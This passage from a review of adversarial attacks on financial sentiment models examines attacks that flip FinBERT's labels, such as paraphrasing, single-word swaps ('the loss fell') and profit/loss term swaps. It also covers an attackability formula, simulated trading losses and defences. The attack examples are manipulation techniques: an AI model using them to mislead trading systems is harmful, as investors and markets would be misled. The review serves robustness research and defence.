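The review describes three weaknesses that the successful paraphrases exploit. The sentences below are simplified illustrations built around the wordings it gives.

| Weakness | Original | Reworded | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison without a direction word | Profit rose to EUR 145m from EUR 112m | Profit reached EUR 145m, compared with EUR 112m | the positive label is lost |
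| Falling loss | The net loss narrowed to EUR 2m | The net loss fell to EUR 2m | positive becomes negative |
| Trigger word | Sales are expected to be between EUR 950m and EUR 1bn | Sales are expected to fall between EUR 950m and EUR 1bn | neutral becomes negative |

These examples come from a paraphrasing attack, which can rewrite a whole sentence, but the falling-loss and trigger-word pairs each differ by only one word. They would therefore be allowed even in a word-level attack limited to one changed word. The flip rates cover paraphrases of every size, so they don't measure how often changing one word was enough.

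An attack based on synonym lists would probably miss both pairs. No thesaurus gives "fall" as a synonym for "be". "Fell" means much the same as "narrowed" when the subject is a loss, but not when it is a road or a price range. A language model can find such replacements because it writes them for a particular sentence. Low success rates for synonym-based attacks are therefore weak evidence that FinBERT can withstand one-word changes.

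Comparisons can mislead both models when they leave out direction words such as "up", "down", "rose" and "fell", which the models rely on. A classifier then has to work out, for example, that 145 is more than 112 and that the larger figure is the newer one. This is even harder when the older figure comes first. A person with financial knowledge can do it at a glance.

This can't be the whole explanation. The review's paraphrase about a profit that "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" can get a neutral label even though it contains two direction words. Unlike the original, it doesn't include the phrase "10 percent". The percentage may have been an important cue, or the classifier may associate "rose" with good news more strongly than it does "increased". Testing each change separately would show which one matters.

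**Falling losses.** Companies often report that a loss or deficit narrowed, shrank or contracted, which is good news. FinBERT can label "narrowed its net loss" correctly, but its label becomes negative when the text says the loss "fell" or "dropped" instead. FinBERT appears to treat "fell" as bad news regardless of what fell.

**Trigger words.** FinBERT labels "sales are expected to fall between EUR 950m and EUR 1bn" as negative, although "fall" here places the figure within a range. This is the least convincing of the three examples, because a hurried reader could make the same mistake. "Sales are expected to fall between 5% and 10%" has almost the same form and does forecast a decline. A careful company would avoid the wording, and an evaluation should check how people read it before counting the negative label as an error.

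### Why adding up words cannot work

Word lists misclassify reports of falling losses because the sentiment depends on the noun and verb together, so better scores for individual words would not help. Let *n* be +1 for a noun such as "profit" and −1 for one such as "loss", and let *v* be +1 for "rose" and −1 for "fell". The news is good when *n* × *v* is +1 and bad when it is −1.

A classifier that scores words separately can only add their scores. It computes *an* + *bv* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are the weights of the noun *n* and the verb *v*, and *c* is a constant. It gives a positive label if the total is above zero.

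| Sentence | Correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit rose | positive | *a* + *b* + *c* |
| Losses fell | positive | −*a* − *b* + *c* |
| Profit fell | negative | *a* − *b* + *c* |
| Losses rose | negative | −*a* + *b* + *c* |

The scores for "profit rose" and "losses fell" must both be above zero. They add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The scores for "profit fell" and "losses rose" must both be below zero, and they also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No weights can meet both conditions, so an additive classifier gets at least one of the four sentences wrong.

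A transformer such as FinBERT uses context, so it can in principle learn that "fell" is good news after "losses". But it may not learn this if its training data seldom requires it. When most sentences are about profits and sales, a rule based mainly on the verb gives the right label nearly every time. Cioboata and Bildea attribute FinBERT's errors to this kind of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on patterns that happen to work in its training data.

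The explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly. One could count the sentences about falling losses and rising costs in FinBERT's training data, add more of them, retrain the model and see whether the errors disappear.

### Swapping "profit" for "loss"

Cioboata and Bildea tested for under-sensitivity by swapping financial terms for their opposites. They started with 657 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, SEntFiN and the Twitter dataset. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 317 that named a company or other specific entity, gave a figure for its performance and were clearly good or bad news. Gemini then used a dictionary of opposites to replace the key financial term, changing "profit" to "loss", "revenue" to "cost" and "earnings" to "losses".

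FinBERT kept its original label on 288 of the 317 sentences. The study counts these as successes, giving a rate of 90.85%, whereas attack success rate usually counts the labels that change. The researchers broke the result down by original label.

| Original label | Sentences | Label unchanged | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 213 | 191 | 89.67% |
| Negative | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| Neutral | 4 | 3 | 75% |

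The paper's text describes the attack as most effective on positive sentences, but the table shows a higher rate for negative ones. The researchers may have been comparing the counts, 191 and 94, instead of the rates. The gap between the rates is 4.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% margin of error of 6.2 points, so the data don't establish a difference in either direction.

Three of the altered sentences show what FinBERT does with the swapped words:

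| Original | Altered | FinBERT's label |
|---|---|---|
| Neste Oil's operating profit rose | its operating cost rose | stays positive |
| Austrian Post's earnings dropped 16% | its losses dropped 16% | stays negative |
| Marimekko's operating profit grew | its operating loss grew | changes from positive to negative |

FinBERT misclassifies the Neste Oil and Austrian Post examples but correctly classifies the one about Marimekko, a Finnish design company. Cioboata and Bildea suggest that the word "loss" and Marimekko's rising figures, from EUR 6.3m to EUR 8.2m, together led to the correct answer. But Neste Oil's figures also rose, from EUR 112m to EUR 145m, and its label did not change.

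The nouns are a likelier explanation. "Loss" is strongly negative on its own, while "cost" is not. Adding "loss" to the Marimekko sentence may have been enough to outweigh "grew". Adding "losses" to the Austrian Post sentence put a second negative word beside "dropped", which would make a negative label even more likely. If so, FinBERT was close to adding up the sentiment of individual words, which gave the right label for Marimekko and the wrong one for Austrian Post. Separate results for each pair of swapped terms would test this, since changing "profit" to "loss" should then flip positive labels much more often than changing "revenue" to "cost".

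The Austrian Post sentence also connects this study to the paraphrasing attack. Leippold and Turetken produced "the loss fell" by rewording a sentence about a shrinking loss, while Cioboata and Bildea produced "losses dropped" by reversing the meaning of one about shrinking earnings. FinBERT labelled both results negative because it gave too much weight to the verb and too little to the noun. This makes it over-sensitive in the first test and under-sensitive in the second.

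### Should every swap have changed the label?

The 90.85% figure includes every unchanged label as a mistake, but some of those labels may have been correct. For example, changing "profit" to "loss" in "Shares fell 8% after the company's profit warning" would give "loss warning", which is still bad news, so the label should stay negative. A sentence may also contain other news that the swap does not affect, such as job cuts or a rise in the dividend. The four sentences that FinBERT first labelled neutral have no clear opposite label.

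The count also doesn't take into account whether the original label was right. If FinBERT wrongly labelled a fall in revenue as positive, the swap would make the sentence describe a fall in costs. The positive label would then be correct, but the study would still record a successful attack. The number of such cases is unknown because the procedure doesn't include having people label the altered sentences.

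The exact figure is doubtful because some swaps may not have called for a new label, but it would take a very large number of these to change the finding that FinBERT often ignores the swapped noun. Suppose that 100 of the 317 swaps should have left the label unchanged and that FinBERT kept its label on all 100. It would still have wrongly kept its label on 188 of the other 217, or 87%.

FinBERT may have learned some of the Financial PhraseBank sentences and their labels during training, which may have made the labels harder to change. Comparing Financial PhraseBank sentences with those from the other two datasets would help show how much this matters.

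Cioboata and Bildea also checked whether the results depended on how FinBERT splits a sentence into word pieces. The swap left the number of pieces unchanged in 96.21% of the pairs, and FinBERT kept its label on 90.82% of these. When the number changed, FinBERT kept its label on 91.67%, but that works out to only 11 of 12 sentences. The larger group still shows that the errors don't depend on words moving to new positions.

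The researchers also suggest, more specifically, that FinBERT's attention mechanism, which controls how much each word affects the representation of the others, concentrates on verbs and numbers. They leave measuring the attention on the swapped words for future work. The labels show that the noun has too little effect, but not which part of the network is responsible.

### A formula for fragile sentences

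Examples such as "the loss fell" show what can go wrong, but a firm would also like to know which of its own sentences are at risk. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose a formula for this that compares two models, as does the similarity ratio that selects GPT-4o's paraphrases. Under their formula, a sentence is easy to attack if some rewording changes its representation a lot in the classifier but only a little in a reference model that measures meaning.

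The formula treats small rewordings as if they were continuous. A list of numbers *u* describes a rewording, and *u* = 0 is the original sentence. The matrix *J*_M contains the rates at which the classifier's representation changes as each number in *u* changes, and *J*_P contains the same rates for the reference model. For small rewordings, the squared distances that the two representations move are approximately

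- *u*ᵀ*Au* in the classifier, where *A* = *J*_Mᵀ*J*_M, and
- *u*ᵀ*Bu* in the reference model, where *B* = *J*_Pᵀ*J*_P.

The attackability index is the largest possible ratio of the two:

λ\* = max (*u*ᵀ*Au* / *u*ᵀ*Bu*), over all *u* other than 0.

This is also the largest generalised eigenvalue of *A* and *B*, the largest λ for which *Au* = λ*Bu* has a nonzero solution *u*. If the attacker may move the reference representation by at most η, the classifier's representation can move by up to η√λ\*.

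In an invented example, a sentence can be altered by changing the verb or moving the comparison. Let *J*_M be a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, and let *J*_P be one with entries 3 and 1. Then *A* has 9 and 4 on its diagonal, and *B* has 9 and 1.

| Change | Squared movement in the classifier | Squared movement in the reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the verb | 9 | 9 | 1 |
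| Move the comparison | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A full change of verb moves the classifier's representation further than moving the comparison does, but it also uses much more of the budget. The generalised eigenvalues are 1 for changing the verb and 4 for moving the comparison, so λ\* = 4. With a budget of η = 0.5, moving the comparison can shift the representation by 0.5 × √4 = 1.0, while changing the verb can shift it by only 0.5 × √1 = 0.5. Mixtures of the two changes have ratios between 1 and 4.

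A large movement changes the label only if it goes towards the boundary between two labels. Let γ be the distance from the sentence's representation to that boundary, and let *w* be a direction of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define

Σ_w = *w*ᵀ*J*_M*B*⁻¹*J*_Mᵀ*w*,

and prove that, in this simplified model, an attacker can change the label exactly when η√Σ_w > γ. The smallest budget that is enough is therefore *Z* = γ / √Σ_w. A sentence with a low *Z* is fragile.

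Suppose γ is 0.7 in the example. If moving the comparison pushes the representation straight towards the boundary, Σ_w is 4 and *Z* is 0.35, so a budget of 0.5 is enough to change the label. If only changing the verb pushes it that way, Σ_w is 1 and *Z* is 0.7, so the same budget is too small. The index λ\* is 4 in both cases, so it alone doesn't determine whether the label will change.

### Does the formula work on FinBERT?

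Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their theory on 190 sentences from Financial PhraseBank that FinBERT had labelled correctly. The reference model was a small version of Sentence-BERT, which produces embeddings of whole sentences. They calculated the formula first with blends of tokens like those used in gradient-based attacks, and then with real paraphrases. They generated the paraphrases by Leippold and Turetken's method, with a median of 35 per sentence. They could use 185 of the 190 sentences in this second calculation.

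Typically, λ\* was about 110 times Σ_w with blended tokens and about 30 times with paraphrases. Both describe squared distances, so the most disruptive rewording moves FinBERT's representation roughly 11 times (blended tokens) or 5 times (paraphrases) as far as any rewording within the same budget can move it towards a different label. Most of the movement an attacker can cause is therefore harmless, and a safety guarantee based on λ\* would be far too pessimistic.

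The value of *Z* was much better for ranking the sentences. When a paraphrase within the median budget could change the label of one sentence but not another, comparing their *Z* values identified the more fragile sentence 91% of the time. The rank correlation between *Z* and the smallest distance at which a paraphrase changed the label was 0.58, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relationship.

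This test is not fully independent, because the researchers computed each sentence's *Z* partly from how far its paraphrases moved FinBERT's scores, then compared *Z* with the effects of those same paraphrases. A stricter test would compute *Z* from one set of paraphrases and use it to predict the effect of others. There is also an unexplained mismatch in the numbers. The correlation covers 184 sentences, described as those with a label change, but a search through all the retained paraphrases found a label change for only about 39% of the 185 sentences.

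*Z* is also a poor guide to the absolute level of risk:

| Method | Sentences whose label could change |
|---|---|
| Search of 4 random paraphrases | 11% |
| Search of 25 random paraphrases | 31% |
| Search of all retained paraphrases | 39% |
| Formula, at the largest budget | 97% |

The gap arises partly because the paraphrases cover so few of the possible rewordings, and partly because the formula assumes that FinBERT's scores keep changing at the same rate, when the effect levels off as a rewording gets larger. The formula also allows blends of several paraphrases, which may not correspond to any real sentence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend using *Z* to rank sentences, not to predict the exact budget an attacker would need.

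The search results are relevant to klementoninvesting's worry about journalists. When the researchers drew only four paraphrases at random, at least one changed the label for 11% of sentences. A single ordinary rewording would change it less often. The 11% figure is a better guide to the effect of everyday variation in wording than the 30% that Leippold and Turetken obtained on the same dataset by selecting the most damaging paraphrases.

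The formula is designed to detect over-sensitivity, but the same two matrices could in principle also reveal under-sensitivity. The smallest generalised eigenvalue identifies the rewording that moves the classifier least for a given movement in the reference model. Swapping "profit" for "cost" should be such a rewording, although the study did not test it.

Either use depends on a reference model that measures meaning well. Many sentence encoders give "profit rose" and "profit fell" similar representations. With one of these as the reference model, the formula would treat the reversal as a minor rewording and mark the sentence as fragile because FinBERT correctly distinguishes the two. Using only paraphrases that human readers have approved would reduce this problem.

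## What could such an attack cost a trading system?

A wrong sentiment label can cost money only if someone trades on it, and the amount depends on how the trading system uses the label. Xie and colleagues estimated the losses by simulating an investor who follows StockNet's forecasts while an attacker posts tweets with one changed word.

### A simulation with one replaced word per tweet

The investor starts with $10,000. Each day, the investor splits the money equally among the stocks that StockNet predicts will rise the next day, then sells them all at the next day's closing prices. If StockNet predicts that 10 of the 88 stocks will rise, each gets 10% of the money. The investor doesn't buy stocks that are predicted to fall, and never shorts them (borrows and sells them to profit from a fall).

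Without the attack, the portfolio fell from $10,000 to $7,500. When the attacker added quote tweets with one replaced word each, it fell to $4,300. The attack therefore cost $3,200, which is 32% of the original stake and 43% of what the investor would otherwise have had left. The paper reports an extra loss of 23% to 32%, and the lower figure is presumably for word deletion, which did less damage. In similar simulations with FinGRU and FinLSTM, replacement again cost more than deletion.

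The strategy lost a quarter of its money even without an attack. Few funds would have kept using it for two years, so the result is weak evidence of how an attack would affect a strategy worth running.

The simulation also has no run with randomly chosen words. Random replacements overturned 4.5% of StockNet's correct forecasts, compared with 16.8% for optimised ones, so some of the $3,200 may come from adding any altered tweet, optimised or not.

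### What the simulation leaves out

The most serious problem is probably that the attacker knows in advance which forecasts will be right. Xie and colleagues attacked only forecasts that turned out to be right, and the trading simulation appears to follow the same rule. Every successful attack then hurts the investor, who either misses a share that rises or buys one that falls. A real attacker would have to attack the wrong forecasts too, which would reduce the fall in accuracy to about a third of its size if the model is right 60% of the time. If the financial damage shrank proportionally, the attacked portfolio would have ended at a little over 60% of its starting value instead of 43%. This rough estimate treats all price moves as equally large.

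The length of the simulation is also unclear. The paper describes it as about two years, but the test data contain only 13% of the dataset's instances, in seven separate periods. If the investor traded only in those periods, the simulation covers roughly 65 trading days. Because the dataset leaves out small price moves, an investor in a simulation on the same data would also trade only in shares that later rose or fell by at least half a percent, which no real investor could identify in advance.

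The trading rules mention no transaction costs, although the investor sells the whole portfolio every day. Suppose buying and selling together cost 0.1% of the money invested. Over 500 trading days, these costs alone would reduce a portfolio by 39%. The investor would end with about 45% of the starting value without the attack and 26% with it, so the gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 19. Over 65 days, the costs would reduce a portfolio by only about 6%.

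The simulation also doesn't limit the size of a position. When StockNet predicts that only one share will rise, all the money goes into it. If an attack makes StockNet wrongly predict that a second share will rise too, half the portfolio goes into that share. A fund that never put more than 2% of its money into one company would lose far less from the same error. A fund might also require other evidence, such as an earnings forecast, before it bought anything. StockNet already uses past prices, but the simulation has no way to overrule its forecast.

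To attack every forecast in the test data, the attacker would have to post 1,408 quote tweets, or about 20 per trading day. Each must be posted before the model makes its forecast, and genuine tweets that arrive later change the input and may undo the attack. Xie and colleagues limit each attack to one word, but they don't limit how often the attacker can post, even though other users or Twitter might notice frequent posting.

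### Why a flip to the opposite label costs more

StockNet has only two possible forecasts, whereas a sentiment classifier can also output "neutral". This difference matters for a fund that both buys and shorts shares. Suppose the fund buys $100,000 of a company's shares on a positive label, does nothing on a neutral one and shorts $100,000 on a negative one, and the share price then moves by 2%.

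| Label | Position | Share rises 2% | Share falls 2% | Average if it rises 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | buy | +$2,000 | −$2,000 | +$200 |
| Neutral | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negative | short | −$2,000 | +$2,000 | −$200 |

If the news is good and the share rises, changing the label from positive to neutral costs the fund the $2,000 it would have earned. Changing it to negative costs $4,000, because the fund also loses $2,000 on the short position. FinGPT's errors under the paraphrasing attack mostly change the label to neutral, whereas FinBERT reverses labels more often, so FinGPT's errors should cost the fund less per flip. A fund that never shorts would miss the $2,000 gain in either case.

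The last column is more useful for estimating the cost of many attacks. Good news does not always raise a share price, so a correct label earns only $200 on average in this example. On average, flipping the label to neutral therefore costs $200, and flipping it to negative costs $400. An attacker who is certain the label changed may still have little idea whether the fund will lose money on that trade.

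Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied a different setting, giving invented news to AI agents that trade shares. They found that an attacker could control the trades, but who profited depended on the market. They simulated accounts with $10,000 of the owner's money over two months. A single false item had little financial effect, and on average left the accounts slightly better off. A persistent campaign of false good news left them $1,309 better off on average, because it pushed the agents to buy in a market that drifted upwards. A campaign of false bad news left them $309 worse off.

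Funds may also average labels before trading, which reduces the effect of a single error. Suppose a system averages the labels of a day's five headlines about a company, then averages the daily scores over a week. Changing one headline from positive (+1) to negative (−1) lowers the daily score by 0.4 and the weekly score by 0.06. A change to neutral has half that effect. Either change may be too small to alter a trade.

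### One day of altered headlines

Klement on Investing predicts that attacks on sentiment models will greatly reduce a trading algorithm's profits and perhaps eliminate them. The paraphrasing study behind that forecast measured changes in labels and accuracy, which are not enough to establish it. Rizvani and colleagues tested a complete trading system that made money before the attack. They altered headlines in ways that readers cannot see rather than substituting words, so their results show how much a text model's errors can cost, but not how easily changing a word could cause them.

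The system traded ten large American shares, including Nvidia, Tesla and JPMorgan, with $1 million of starting capital. For each share it calculated

score = *w*ₚ × predicted price change + *w*ₙ × average news sentiment.

A neural network predicted the next day's price change from the previous 50 days of prices and trading volumes. FinBERT scored the headlines, and the system averaged the scores over seven days. The weights *w*ₚ and *w*ₙ added up to 1. The system bought when the total was above a threshold, shorted when it was below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise held cash. The researchers tuned the weights and threshold on earlier data and included trading costs.

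From February 2024 to April 2025, the system earned 19.2% without an attack, while a version that ignored the news earned 7.9%. The researchers ran about 8,000 simulated attacks, each altering the headlines about one company on one day. One kind of alteration stopped the software from recognising the company and lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or about $37,000. The other made good news look bad to FinBERT and lowered the return by an average of 3.2 points, or about $32,000.

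The worst attack, which corrupted one day of input, lowered the return by 17.7 points, leaving a gain of 1.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of annual returns, but the figure covers all 14 months and corresponds to about 15 points a year. Reading the news had added 11.3 points to the system's return, so in this case the system would have earned more without it.

A wrong trade on one day can matter this much because it changes how much money the system has for later trades. That also makes the outcome hard for an attacker to predict. Altering the Tesla headlines of 28 February 2024 produced the worst result, while altering the Nvidia headlines a day later raised the return by 4.6 points.

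The average losses of 3 to 4 points are more informative than the worst case, but they need a control. The researchers compared every attack with the same undisturbed run. If that run was lucky, any small disturbance would tend to lower the return. Removing headlines at random, or rewording them without trying to fool the classifier, would show how much of the loss comes from the attack.

A word-level attacker would probably cause less damage than this. Rizvani and colleagues altered all of a company's headlines for the day, and an attacker who could reword only one would move the average much less. But they also limited the attacker to a single day. Repeated attacks might do more harm, although the losses would not simply add up, since later attacks could cancel earlier ones.

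The researchers also surveyed 27 finance practitioners, contacted privately. Twelve worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. Nineteen said AI was at least somewhat common in their industry for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, nine thought it very realistic, and two thought it unrealistic. The question covered every kind of manipulated news, including plain falsehoods, so the answers are weak evidence that swapping synonyms would work. The sample was also small, and people who worry about the subject may have been more willing to reply.

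### Who could get altered text into a feed?

Markets react to false text. A 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account sent the Dow Jones index down 143.5 points (Gambini, 2015, *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*). Daily Maverick (2013) cited Reuters data showing that the tweet briefly erased $136.5 billion from the S&P 500's value. The tweet was a false report from a trusted source, so the episode is not evidence about the effect of small wording changes.

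Klement on Investing objects that altering a professional news feed would be much harder than posting a tweet. In the survey by Rizvani and colleagues, 16 of the 27 practitioners said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their models. An outsider who only posts an altered copy of an article online would probably have no effect on those models.

Social media are far more open, since anyone can post, and a system that collects every tweet mentioning a share may collect the attacker's too. Wang and Saxena report that brokers including Robinhood now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them, so the number of such systems may also be growing. But the attacker's post still has to compete with everything else in the feed.

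In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how many hostile posts it takes to lower a trading system's returns. They simulated a group of AI agents trading Apple shares for one month in 2021, using social media, news and company accounts. Adding randomly positive or negative posts did not lower returns. Persistently negative posts lowered the month's return by 0.6 percentage points when they made up 15% of the posts the system read, and by 3.2 points at 30%. The researchers assumed that these openly negative posts would get past any filter. A single quote tweet that repeats the original news with one odd word is a much weaker signal, unless the attacker has optimised it against the particular model.

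Tetik (2026), in *When bots mislead markets*, found similar thresholds for measured sentiment. In simulations with 1,091 financial tweets, bots that amplified negative sentiment critically distorted the measurement when they made up 20% of the stream, while positive bots had to make up 40%. The classifier's accuracy score stayed stable even as the measurement error grew, so a firm that checked only the score might miss the problem. The study did not measure trading losses.

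### Companies that write for machine readers

A company can get its text into a professional feed much more easily than other attackers can, because news services distribute the announcements it writes. It also needs only one version of an announcement that fools the classifier, rather than a new attack every day.

Companies have good reason to think about machine readers. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

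Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, investigated whether companies write differently because software reads their filings. They identified machine readers as internet addresses that downloaded filings in batches. Companies that could expect more of these downloads published filings that software could process more easily. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful association with machine readability.

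The stronger evidence is that companies with many expected machine downloads began to avoid words on the Loughran–McDonald list after 2011. The list, published that year, showed companies which words software would count as negative. These companies did not similarly avoid words from the Harvard dictionary, an older general-purpose list that researchers had long used to measure the tone human readers perceive. If the companies had just had better news to report, or wanted to sound more cheerful to everyone, words from both lists should have become rarer.

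Cao and colleagues' 2023 version, published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, extends the comparison to BERT, which became available in 2018. Negative sentiment measured by software again fell with greater machine readership. According to Cao's summary, the effect was stronger among companies with more to gain, such as those needing outside finance, and those with less to lose, such as those facing a lower risk of lawsuits.

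This is good evidence that companies adapt their wording to software, but it does not show that any company searches for the one synonym that flips FinBERT's label, or that the new wording misleads anyone. A company may avoid a word on the negative list because the software would wrongly count it as negative. "Claims", for example, is on the list but can be a routine term in an insurer's report, so a neutral substitute might make the software's score more accurate.

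If companies do use wording to hide bad news from software, the cost to a fund would differ from the losses in the simulations. The software's typical error would be to score a negative statement as neutral. A fund that shorts shares would miss some profitable trades, and one that only buys might hold a share for too long. Each error could be small, but it would affect every fund that used a similar classifier and recur with each new filing.

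### Has anyone attacked a live system this way?

No published study documents a word-level attack on a live trading system. Xie and colleagues used historical tweets, and Rizvani and colleagues altered stored headlines in a simulation. Cao and colleagues measured how companies wrote real filings, but did not track any particular fund's trades.

The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A fund that lost a few percentage points of return might blame ordinary bad trades, especially if it was still making money. Rizvani and colleagues point out that the fund would have no attack-free run for comparison. Even if it found the misread sentence, the wording might look like a journalist's or a company's normal choice. A fund that discovered an attack would also have little reason to publicise it.

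An attacker who makes a fund lose $3,200 does not receive that money. To profit, the attacker would also have to trade on the expected price movement, and the fund's orders would have to be large enough to move the price. Someone who can post anything on social media may find it simpler to move the price with a false rumour than with a carefully chosen synonym. A company that wants a higher share price has a more direct incentive, because it benefits if enough investors' software rates its announcement too favourably.

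## Which defences lower the success rate?

A firm can defend a sentiment classifier by training it on attacked texts, rejecting suspicious texts, or rewriting texts before classifying them. Liu and colleagues tested training and rejection on FinBERT. Training on attacked texts worked best, but ChameleonAttack still succeeded 75% of the time.

### Training, filters and detectors on FinBERT

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data under their correct labels. If FinBERT labels "profit climbed" neutral, the developer adds that phrase to the data as positive and trains the model again. In its full form, the training minimises the average over all texts of

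max loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*), taken over every permitted alteration *x*′ of the text *x*.

The developer therefore has to look for the most damaging version of each text in every round, which makes training slow.

A perplexity filter rejects texts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. A trained detector is a second classifier that distinguishes altered texts from genuine ones. Both defences leave FinBERT unchanged.

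The table shows average success rates on Financial PhraseBank. The brackets show how many of the attacks the filter or detector caught.

| Defence | TextFooler | GCG | ChameleonAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 75.4% | 92.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 5.2% (72%) | 60.5% (34%) | 88.0% (11%) |
| Trained detector | 4.5% (81%) | 55.0% (46%) | 85.0% (12%) |
| Adversarial training | 2.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |

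The paper's text gives slightly different catch rates for the detector: 80%, 45% and 15%.

Adversarial training removed 71% of TextFooler's successes, 47% of GCG's and 19% of ChameleonAttack's. Only TextFooler swaps words, so its result is the most relevant here, but it is also the least informative because TextFooler rarely succeeded even without a defence, probably due to strict settings. The results don't show whether training would also remove 71% of the successes of a stronger word-swapping attack.

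The catch rates don't fit the success rates. If the perplexity filter had blocked 72% of TextFooler's successful texts, the success rate would have dropped from 7.0% to 2.0%, not 5.2%. The other five combinations have the same mismatch. Perhaps the catch rates include failed attacks, and the texts that fool FinBERT are harder to catch than the ones that don't.

Liu and colleagues do not report false alarms or accuracy on unaltered text, and both matter to a firm. If one headline in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that flags 72% of attacks and 5% of genuine headlines would flag 72 attacks and 4,995 genuine headlines out of 100,000. Nearly 99% of its alarms would be false.

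Sultana and colleagues set their perplexity filter to flag only 1% of genuine texts. At that setting, it missed at least 91% of the texts from the stronger of their two attacks, which uses language models to write fluent alterations. Odd wording is also an unreliable sign that an attack has worked. Among 500 altered review sentences, Enhos and colleagues found many unnatural ones that the classifier still labelled correctly and several fluent ones that it mislabelled.

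### Defences that meet an unfamiliar attack

A defence that stops the attacks it was built for may do nothing against others. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) shows this with numerical loan data. The researchers trained a transformer on data altered by FGSM, a simple gradient-based attack, and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid.

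| Test data | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| FGSM | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.855 | 0.852 |

The training more than reversed the damage from FGSM but did not improve the ranking under random noise. The trained model also did better on attacked data than on unaltered data, which is suspicious. FGSM normally uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the changes may have revealed the label, and a model that learned to rely on them would not be robust.

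Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared training methods on general text. The table shows their results for BERT on short film reviews. The training times are for RoBERTa on a similar dataset, relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under TextFooler | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 3.9% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 86.3% | 6.7% | 2.6 |
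| PGD | 85.9% | 12.9% | 6.3 |
| Label smoothing | 86.6% | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 86.0% | 38.1% | 1.1 |

FreeLB and PGD are forms of adversarial training that shift the word embeddings slightly instead of swapping real words. They did not reduce accuracy here but helped little, perhaps because a slightly shifted embedding rarely matches that of a real word. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct label a probability below 1. TTSO++ divides the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of about 10 during training before converting them to probabilities.

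The TTSO++ result looks impressive for so little extra training time, but it needs a further test. Suppose a two-label model learns to separate the labels by a raw-score gap of 20. Dividing the gap by 10 gives a probability of 0.88. If the finished model skips the division, the probability is 0.999999998, and an edit that cuts the gap to 15 only lowers it to 0.9999997. TextFooler uses falls in probability to choose its edits, so it would have almost nothing to guide it, though the model might be as easy to fool as before. Wang and Lin credit the method with correcting overconfidence, but they ran the attacks with default settings. An attack that used the raw scores, or tried every permitted edit, would show how much of the gain is real.

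### Loan descriptions

The closest financial evidence on adversarial training with text comes from lending. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) studied transformers that predict default partly from the descriptions borrowers write on peer-to-peer lending sites. Small changes to the text that preserved its meaning could substantially alter the predictions. Adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing their accuracy.

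Such errors lead to mispriced loans. For example, if rewording a description lowers the predicted risk of default on a $10,000 loan from 10% to 6%, and a default loses the whole sum, the lender underestimates its expected loss by $400. An honest borrower could also be charged too much because of an unlucky choice of words. In an economic analysis, Schwab and Kriebel found that robust models reduced mispricing and left both lenders and borrowers better off. The setting is realistic because borrowers write their own descriptions, much as companies write their own press releases.

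Schwab and Kriebel also tried topic modelling, which represents a description by the subjects it covers. They found this representation more stable and easier to interpret. It would work poorly for sentiment analysis, because "profit rose" and "profit fell" are about the same subject.

### Undoing the substitutions

Enhos and colleagues built their defence from the same dictionaries as their attack, which list substitutions known to change a model's label. The defence assumes that every incoming text has been attacked:

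1. It corrects spelling, then looks for words that the dictionary lists as harmful replacements.
2. It changes them back, producing several versions if a word could have replaced more than one original.
3. The classifier labels each version and the text as received, and the majority wins. After a tie, the defence reverses the label of the received text.

On IMDb film reviews, this defence cut TextFooler's success rate from 99% to about 9%, and PWWS's from 97% to about 25%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 91.9%, the highest among the five defences compared. Building a full dictionary takes under an hour on one modern graphics processor. Enhos and colleagues estimate that running the defence takes about one extra pass through the classifier, though labelling many versions of a text would take more computation.

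The test favours the defence. Enhos and colleagues collected the harmful substitutions with a modified TextFooler and generated the test attacks against the undefended model, whereas an attacker who knew the dictionary could avoid every word in it.

The defence also repairs less than the paper suggests. It replaced only 22.1% of the altered words, though 78.7% of those replacements restored the original word. FGWS, an older defence that replaces rare words with common ones, replaced 68.9% of the altered words and restored the original in 42.0% of those cases. FGWS therefore restored about 29% of all the altered words, and the new defence about 17%.

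The dictionary has to match the model. When Enhos and colleagues used BERT's dictionary to protect a convolutional network, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 62.3%, compared with 90.5% with the network's own dictionary. In financial text, a dictionary that changes "fell" back to "narrowed" would correct "the loss fell" but would also turn "sales fell" into "sales narrowed". The rule for ties would also be a problem, because it assumes two labels and "neutral" has no opposite.

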